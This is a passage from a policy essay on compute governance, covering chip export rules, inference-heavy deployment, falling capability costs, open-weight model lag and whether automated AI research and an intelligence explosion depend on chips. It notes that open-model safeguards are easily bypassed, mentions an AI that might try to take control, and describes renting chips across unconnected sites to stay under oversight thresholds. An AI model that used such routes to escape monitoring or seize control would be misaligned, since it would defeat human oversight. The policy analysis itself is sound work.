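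A limit on capacity covers both training and inference, so officials don't need to find out which one a customer is doing. It can also apply long after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre needs permission if it starts using chips it has already installed to provide restricted access.

Governing inference-heavy deployment would probably start with customer checks like the ones this rule requires. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre won't provide this information, the law will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of a restricted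 company.

These checks show who is renting but very little about what they are doing, and inference is harder to oversee than a large training run. A training run usually needs one big site, or several with very fast links, because its chips have to keep exchanging data. Copies of a finished model can run separately. If each copy needed one H100, a million copies would draw at least 1,250 megawatts, based on the power use of a 20,000-chip cluster. That is a huge amount for one site, but split evenly across 100 sites it is 12.5 megawatts each, half of what that cluster draws.

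Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI as inference grows. This is a serious problem for using his report to argue that chips will keep control open, because greater demand for inference makes compute more valuable but also lets more providers supply compute.

The November rule seems to have this weakness because it counts capacity at one data centre or across data centres that share resources and workloads. As the law firms describe it, a company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites without reaching the limit anywhere. Those 14,000 chips would be poorly suited to a single training run but well suited to running separate copies of a model. BIS can require a licence in other cases by notifying the companies involved, but it would first have to learn about the arrangement.

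If every provider used its billing records to report how much capacity each customer rented and who owned that customer, one office could add up the totals. The reports would have to come from many countries, and they would miss developers that run models in their own data centres. A government would have to place duties on developers themselves to cover the AI labour they use internally. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make developers disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them, because a company could otherwise make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

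A stronger measure would limit total running capacity. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, has proposed holding China's total AI compute to 10 percent of the American level. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the plan and objects that chips differ too much for officials to learn what they need from one total, and that a concentration of the best chips is more worrying than a large number of weak ones.

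Heim told ChinaTalk that inference generally depends more on fast memory than training does, so limits on memory may restrict deployment more than limits on processing speed. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that American controls restricted training much more effectively than inference. For some time after the controls began, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which was well suited to inference.

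Rules could also depend on how much compute a model uses when it runs. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest amount of reasoning that a customer can request in one call, and to test for dangerous abilities at that level. Developers would also keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, and auditors could ask to see them. Regulators could adopt all of this without waiting for new research. But a limit per call is a poor measure of an agent's compute use, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to finish one task. A rule meant to limit AI labour would have to count compute per task or per customer. Even then, no provider could count the compute used by someone running an open-weight model on their own chips.

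Ord suggests adjusting the training thresholds as well. A law could cover every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and smaller models, perhaps down to 10<sup>24</sup>, if their developers have prepared them for heavy inference. This would cover more of the dangerous systems but make it harder to say who has to comply.

### Better models and cheaper models

Running more copies of a model doesn't help much if the task needs a better model. For example, ten thousand mediocre hackers may never find a flaw that one excellent hacker would. On such tasks, a rival with a tenth of the chips and a slightly better model could do better.

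A large lead in compute has produced only a modest lead in quality. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones by release date, despite the 16-to-one gap in compute. According to the Institute for Progress, the compute gap alone should put them about 13 months behind, but Chinese companies make up half of that lag by training their models on the answers of American ones. Quality also improves slowly as compute grows. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error in the well-known scaling trends takes about a million times more compute. At that rate, 16 times more compute removes only about 13 percent of the error.

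Ord's work on inference gives a partial reply. When answers are easy to check, as in much of mathematics and programming, a user can apply 1,000 times more compute to a hard problem and often get a better result. A side with more chips can therefore use some of them to get better answers rather than more answers, until extra compute stops helping. This probably applies to parts of hacking, where it is easy to check whether a program has broken in. Extra compute is less likely to help with tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

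The Lawfare article rejects chip controls more broadly, on the grounds that three years of restrictions failed to open a lasting gap. As evidence it cites OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from making popular models. But anyone can run an open-weight model, including on American chips, so the figures don't show whose chips the models run on and are poor evidence about who controls AI labour.

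Falling prices are a more serious problem. Heim gave the example of a task that once took 500 hours on a chip and now takes 100. He warned that it is hard to base security policy on any particular ability, because each one becomes easier to get over time. Suppose a small group can afford to run one copy of an advanced model and the leading country can run 10,000. If running costs fall a thousandfold, the group can run 1,000 copies and the country 10 million. The country can still run 10,000 times as many copies, which may be enough if it wants a larger economy or needs to defend itself against the group. But its lead in chips won't prevent the group from doing something terrible if 1,000 copies are enough to do it.

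## The case that chip controls fade as costs fall, whenever AI arrives

Some researchers think compute governance will work only for a limited time, because AI keeps getting cheaper. A new capability is expensive at first, so governments can keep it from most people by controlling chips. Later it becomes so cheap that the same controls stop almost no one.

On this view, the date when transformative AI arrives matters less than how quickly its capabilities get cheaper afterwards. Even chip mechanisms ready years before arrival would eventually stop working.

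### A temporary era

Lennart Heim, a leading advocate of compute governance, described it as temporary in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*. At the time, training a leading model took more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations were doing this, and probably fewer than 30. A regulator could plausibly track that few, mostly by asking the cloud companies that rented them the chips.

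Wiblin worried that better algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a home computer. Officials would then have to monitor every small collection of chips, which would be impractical and invasive. According to the interview's summary, this was only a decade or two away, and the top laboratories' decision to stop publishing their latest algorithms might delay it, but not for very long.

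Heim and Wiblin thought the only lasting replacement for chip controls was for governments and police to have better AI than criminals and terrorists. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the internet for attacks and stop them. They would have to act far too quickly for people to follow or approve each decision, and both men found this more terrifying than reassuring. Heim was somewhat more hopeful than Wiblin. He pointed out that most people don't want to do terrible things, and that a model anyone could train might no longer be dangerous if the defenders' models were much better.

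The replacement for chip controls also depends on chips. A government that wants its AI to beat everyone else's has to keep a lead in compute, so chip allocation would still matter after officials gave up tracking small users.

Since 2023, new estimates have suggested that training costs fall faster than researchers thought, and companies have started to publish powerful open-weight models within months of the best closed ones. These releases often give a small group a capability long before it could afford to train its own model.

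### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to explain how a lead in compute can last even though each capability spreads. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. How many operations, *b*, the money buys depends on the price and speed of chips:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)

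How well the resulting model performs, *p*, depends on how efficiently the training algorithms use those operations:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*)

Combining the two gives performance as a function of spending:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

As chips and algorithms improve, the same spending buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Since performance rises with spending, a developer can also reach the old level of performance by spending less, which is the access effect.

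The access effect can be very large. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. The price performance of AI chips was doubling about every two years, which alone would have reduced the cost only to about $250. The rest of the drop must have come from elsewhere, mainly from better algorithms.

These improvements help everyone, including the leader. Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual all keep their budgets constant. The large company reaches a new capability first. It has moved on to something better by the time the smaller company reaches that capability, and it has advanced further by the time the individual does.

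In practice, leading developers also increase their budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, those developers get 15 times as much effective compute each year, while someone who keeps using the same chips gets only three times as much. Leaders can widen the gap further by keeping their best algorithms secret.

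This advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task barely improves the results. At a ceiling, a company with more chips can still run more copies of its model, but it can't get a noticeably better one.

A lead in performance doesn't stop other people from acquiring a dangerous capability. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains just as useful for that purpose after the leader has built something better. Suppose this capability takes 1,000 units of training compute when it first appears. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years it takes

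1,000 / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

units. If efficiency triples every year, the requirement falls to about 111 units after two years. If it improves sixfold every year, the requirement falls to about 28. Cheaper chips would roughly halve the cost again, so those 28 units would cost about as much as 14 did at the start.

A government that began work on a chip mechanism only when the capability appeared would be much too late to contain it. Even on the fastest schedule, which takes 5.5 years, the requirement would have fallen to about 2.4 units with threefold yearly gains and 0.05 units with sixfold yearly gains.

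### How fast costs fall

Researchers disagree a great deal about how fast the compute needed for a given result is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that it halves every six to eight months, a roughly three- to fourfold improvement per year. More recent estimates are higher.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they needed models of different sizes with the same training recipe. They had enough data on only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Once they knew how much capability rose with compute within a family, they could attribute the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data.

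The central estimate is a sixfold improvement each year, but the two older Llama families imply a fourfold or fivefold improvement and the newest implies a 20-fold one. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) more directly measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of 13 capability levels, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median decline is 16-fold per year, while an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is nearly 60-fold. MIRI expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

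Individual models can distort these results. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Algorithms didn't improve that much in a week. The estimate for that level is an implausible 30,000 times a year, and it remains very high even without Grok 3.

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them for the tests, and that newer models use more compute per answer. But the same critic, relying partly on MIRI's data, forecast that the requirement would fall about 13-fold over the next year, so the disagreement was smaller than it first appeared.

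The higher and lower estimates also measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly anyone can reproduce a capability that already exists. Ho and colleagues mainly study how much algorithmic improvements help the leaders. Followers can save a lot of compute through distillation, which is training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate.

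Catch-up matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a terrorist can misuse a cheap model whether or not it learned from an expensive one. The relevant rate is therefore probably higher than the older estimates, although the data are too poor to tell by how much. Part of the apparent saving may also be a shift from training to inference. If a model is cheap to train because it reasons at greater length, it needs more chips to run.

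*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small developers benefit less from better algorithms, because some innovations seem to help much more in large training runs. For very small runs of about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. But the paper's experiments used far less compute than leading models do, and the result may not hold at larger scales.

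The Epoch AI newsletter reviews most of this work, and its author's personal best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies several estimates to the 1,000-unit example. The last column shows how long until a group with a hundredth of the original compute could train an equally capable model.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Wait for the smaller group |
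|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates | 3 times | 111 units | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 28 units | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's best guess | 10 times | 10 units | 2 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20 times | 2.5 units | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, highest summary figure | 60 times | 0.3 units | 1.1 years |

Even on the older estimates, the smaller group waits less time than it takes to develop and deploy a new chip mechanism.

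### How far open-weight models trail

A group that can download a suitable model doesn't have to wait until it can train one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The gap is similar for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, Britain's AI Security Institute found in tests that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026, so the gap may no longer be shrinking.

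The true gap could be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests show. If so, Epoch AI's four months would be nearly eight. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may exaggerate the gap by running them badly. Both figures also count from a closed model's release, so defenders would have longer to prepare if its developer warned them as soon as it discovered the capability internally.

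The developer of an open model can also provide a little extra time by delaying its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, decided to delay publishing its open model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After publication, nobody can take back the copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily get around the safeguards of open models because no one controls access to them.

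The time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available therefore depends mainly on how far the best developer willing to publish its model trails the frontier. Chip controls may still help by slowing that developer. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but behind the American frontier. If a chip shortage keeps Z.ai a few months further behind, everyone who depends on its models waits too. The Institute for Progress's estimates of how much the compute gap delays Chinese models suggest that the controls can gain months but probably not years.

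### A few good answers or thousands of copies

Limits on chips still constrain anyone who needs to run many copies of a free model, such as a government that wants AI to read every citizen's messages. This constraint gradually weakens as running costs fall.

Chip controls do very little about harms that require only a few good answers from a model. Someone who wants help making a toxic chemical or a pathogen can stop asking once the model has given a usable answer. Ord's argument that high running costs make stolen models less useful is weakest for these harms. Even if the model cost $10,000 an hour to run, as in his example of an expensive early system, a determined group could probably afford ten hours.

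Some biological tools don't take much compute to train either. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. That is a hundred-thousandth of the European Union's threshold for extra obligations on general-purpose models. Limits on large training runs would not cover a dangerous tool of this size.

Hacking can be either kind of harm. MIRI cites a paper in which language models developed working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) for about $24 each. A criminal can easily pay that, and even a thousand exploits would cost only $24,000. MIRI therefore thinks that whether a model can do a dangerous task matters more than how much inference the task takes. The critic replied that today's models are far from able to cause a catastrophe so cheaply, and that running costs do matter for the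 hardest useful tasks. Chip limits would be more useful against someone trying to break into thousands of well-defended networks at once, because that could require many copies of a model working for a long time.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a biological attacker who gets a good answer from an AI still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A government can intervene at each of these steps, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These interventions would work whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

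### Buying time for defences

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. They want governments to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Heim, who advocates chip controls, co-wrote the paper, so someone can accept this argument and still support those controls.

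Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that officials can limit who builds the most advanced systems by concentrating on the few places with huge numbers of chips. But to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists indefinitely, she writes, they would have to watch more and more people as the capability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces of uranium in soil put anyone with a large enough plot of land under suspicion.

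Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous capability spreads. During this period, governments could stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly and help power companies improve their security. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, and would also like developers to forecast dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start earlier.

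Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of controls. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose risks society can manage largely as it has managed those of earlier technologies. For example, security researchers have long had free tools that find some software flaws far better than any unaided person, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object strongly to export controls, but they think trying to stop the spread of AI can gain a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo the effort.

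Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that, for a time during the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that the American government has done little to improve resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a delay of a few months may matter a great deal at the right time. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". During this period, the leading developer can use its model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and an open-weight model will match it in five. A chip rule that delays the open model by two months would give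 the hospitals time to finish. The same delay would matter much less three years later, when most of the hospitals that were ever going to fix the flaws will have done so.

A chip mechanism can lengthen this period only if it is already working when the capability appears. One that starts working later can still provide a limited delay for each capability that follows, but the delay helps only if defenders use it.

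More time helps less when attack is much easier than defence. A developer with an excellent model of proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Vaccines and better disease monitoring can take years to prepare, so a delay of a few months may end before they are ready. Such a delay would postpone the danger but leave people almost as vulnerable as before. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats appear within a few years. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that tried to take control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

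In such cases governments may have to stop anyone from developing the capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance, such as moratoria on specific areas of research, and mention a proposal for leading developers to pause together. But a pause becomes harder to maintain as costs fall and more developers can break it, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even strict oversight of compute could completely prevent this. Chip controls are most useful near the beginning of a pause, when only a few developers have enough compute to go further, provided those developers need more chips to keep making progress.

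## Does AI-driven research still depend on chips?

The argument that control stays open after the first transformative systems arrive depends on automated research needing more and more chips for experiments. A lead would then widen slowly, and chip limits would remain effective. If research can instead speed up on the chips a company already owns, the first systems may settle who has control before any late governance mechanism is ready.

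AI-driven research uses chips for two purposes. Testing ideas by training and running trial models takes experiment compute. AI researchers, unlike human ones, also need inference compute to think. Most published arguments are about experiment compute, but inference compute may matter more for chip rules.

### How much of the research AI already does

The best evidence on automation comes from AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings much of it together. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26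 percent in August. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, but give no comparable number.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures of productivity. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported a gain of about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of these figures are people's own impressions, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, but all the figures show an increase.

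It is much less clear that AI has started to improve faster as a result. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Eight times as much code without a clear acceleration could mean that something other than code, such as chips for experiments, is holding research back. It could also mean that the new code is mostly unimportant, or that its benefits take a year to reach finished models. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

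### The loop and what could slow it

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems take over more research tasks and do them faster. This in effect enlarges the research workforce, which then builds still better systems. If this loop greatly accelerates progress through better software alone, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion. A company can use a better model for research almost at once, but a better chip must first be manufactured. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Chip controls clearly affect those two loops, but their effect on the software loop is harder to judge.

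The AI research workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ. In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens when working on research tasks for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

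The calculation assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research and that an expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. Ord's work on inference gives reason to doubt the second assumption. If expert work took 100 times as many tokens and research got only a tenth of the inference compute, the range would fall to between 2,000 and 200,000, and the low end is no larger than a present-day research staff.

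Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow the loop:

- Diminishing returns set in as researchers use up the easy ideas, and extra researchers may duplicate each other's work.
- Shortages of compute for experiments, or of data for training, could hold back even an enormous workforce. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support the current pace. In programming and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can check the answers.
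- Some research tasks may resist automation. One theoretical model finds that fast enough automation could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which tasks will prove hard.
- Some steps simply take time. A training run can last three months or more.

Time may be the most neglected of these frictions. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each round of the loop takes. Economists' models can produce growth that goes to infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even without that, growth could still be faster than exponential. Chips also affect the time per round, since a training run of a given size takes roughly twice as long on half as many chips.

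### Whether each gain pays for the next

Researchers use a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, to measure the balance between a growing workforce and diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* offers a simple test of whether the quality of the algorithms at least doubles when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If it does, each round of improvement is more than enough to drive the next, and progress accelerates.

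Chan and colleagues write the speed at which software improves as

*dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour. The exponent λ says how much extra labour helps, and β says how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so *E* = *kA*, with *k* depending on how many chips there are to run AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* then rises as *A* does if λ is greater than β. Since *r* is λ/β, this is the same as *r* being greater than 1.

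Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With those values, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

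The estimates are uncertain, as Chan and colleagues discuss at length. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval for *r* extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data use the number of authors on published papers as a measure of research effort. They also come from years in which compute grew very fast, and some software ideas, including the transformer design behind current language models, help mainly in large training runs. Some of the progress credited to research effort may therefore have come from extra compute, in which case *r* would be lower for a company that couldn't get more chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could make the true value higher. A more capable AI may also contribute more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

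Those estimates describe fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in people or compute. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point, compounded. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half.

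This is the best available evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, but it is fairly weak. The 9 percent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it has been rising. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note. It also doesn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

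In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the usual models, which treat research labour as a single quantity. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same stock of inference compute has to cover more and more tasks and the population of AI researchers never grows.

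Tadepalli estimates the return, *r*, separately for capability and efficiency. It is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects how widely the published inputs disagree. A firmer result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself seems to depend mostly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten.

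### Whether researchers can replace experiments

None of these estimates of *r* deals properly with experiments. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model but calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company's millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on. Or they might choose experiments so carefully that they need far fewer.

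Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research output *F* depends equally on experiment compute *K* and research labour *L*:

*F* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. With one unit of each, output is 1. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experiment compute stays the same, and half of the experiment compute is then taken away.

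| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Fall in output when experiment compute is then halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times | about 50 percent |
| 1 | 10 times | about 29 percent |
| 2 | about 30 times | about 5 percent |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour could only double output. A company that automated its research would gain little, and a government that limited its experiments could undo half of that gain. At σ = 2, the company would progress much faster, and the limit would barely slow it.

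Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as renting chips became cheaper relative to wages.

Their baseline model, in which research simply uses compute, gives σ = 2.58. In the example above, a hundredfold rise in labour would then multiply output by about 35, and halving experiment compute would reduce it by only about 3 percent. Their other model, in which what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the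 number of experiments also rises.

The same data support opposite conclusions because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages. If they were buying raw compute, they bought more as it got cheaper and used it in place of people. But if they were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent more on them even as each one got more expensive, presumably because people couldn't do the job instead.

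Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, a software-driven explosion is plausible as long as returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and by so much that human researchers alone would already have set one off. They find this condition fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This fixed ratio means that research compute can't vary when their second model holds training compute constant, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The ratio itself may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent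 of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model.

In practice, AI-driven research may come to depend less on chips. Researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, and better predictions would let them skip some expensive tests. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Companies devote a large share of their compute to experiments, which suggests that they still find them hard to do without, but this doesn't show whether a much larger and more capable workforce would need them as much.

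### A cap on all chips

σ matters less than it first appears because AI researchers also run on chips. If a government halves all the chips available for research, not just those for experiments, experiment compute and AI labour both fall by half. The function in the example gives half the output for half of both inputs, so output falls by half whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. A cap on total chips therefore reduces research output even where a cap on experiments would barely affect it. This holds as long as AI does nearly all the research, since a chip cap doesn't reduce the number of human researchers.

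If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a developer whose compute was halved could get around this constraint by also halving the size of its largest training runs. It could then run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each would be smaller. Its algorithms might improve about as quickly, but it would be using them to train smaller models.

In the growth model of Chan and colleagues, halving the number of chips delays a software takeoff but doesn't prevent it. Fewer chips mean a smaller *k*, which reduces the whole right-hand side of the equation by a constant factor, so with half the chips every step takes 2<sup>λ</sup> times as long. The value of *r* doesn't change, because it depends only on λ and β. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion don't include the size of the compute stock either.

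The following figures, calculated from that equation with several estimates of *r*, show how long a tenfold speed-up would take after full automation if the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months with all the chips. λ is set to 1, so doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues' average λ of 1.40 is rather high, because it implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli assumes that λ can't exceed 1, as do Whitfill and Wu.

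| Value of *r* | Tenfold speed-up with all the chips | With half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli, efficiency) | 7.6 years | 15.2 years |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate in Chan and colleagues) | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 1.39 (from their average values) | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 (their highest central estimate) | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

With λ at 1.40, halving the chips would stretch their 17 months to about 45.

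How far *r* is above 1 evidently matters too. A chip mechanism usually takes 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy. If work on one began on the day of full automation, it might be ready before the tenfold speed-up if *r* were 1.07, because the explosion would be so slow. At any of the other values it would come too late, unless some quicker measure had already restricted the chips.

A cap also adds less delay the later it is imposed, because it stretches only the time that remains. In the case where *r* is 1.39, the speed-up takes 23 months. Halving the chips at the start adds another 23 months, but halving them 18 months in adds only 5. This supports the deadline argument, although it puts the deadline at the start of an acceleration rather than when transformative AI first appears.

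The model holds the number of chips constant before and after automation, which probably understates what chip limits can do. In practice, better AI earns money and attracts investment, which buy more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model. There it can push the total feedback over the threshold, even though their 2026 estimate gives software alone only about three fifths of the strength it needs. If that estimate is right, freezing the supply of chips could prevent an acceleration rather than just delay it, at least until the software loop became strong enough by itself.

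Laboratories are also giving more of their chips to AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share probably started very low, and nobody outside the company knows how high it is now. But the growth shows that automated research has begun to compete with experiments for chips.

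### Slowing research while other uses go on

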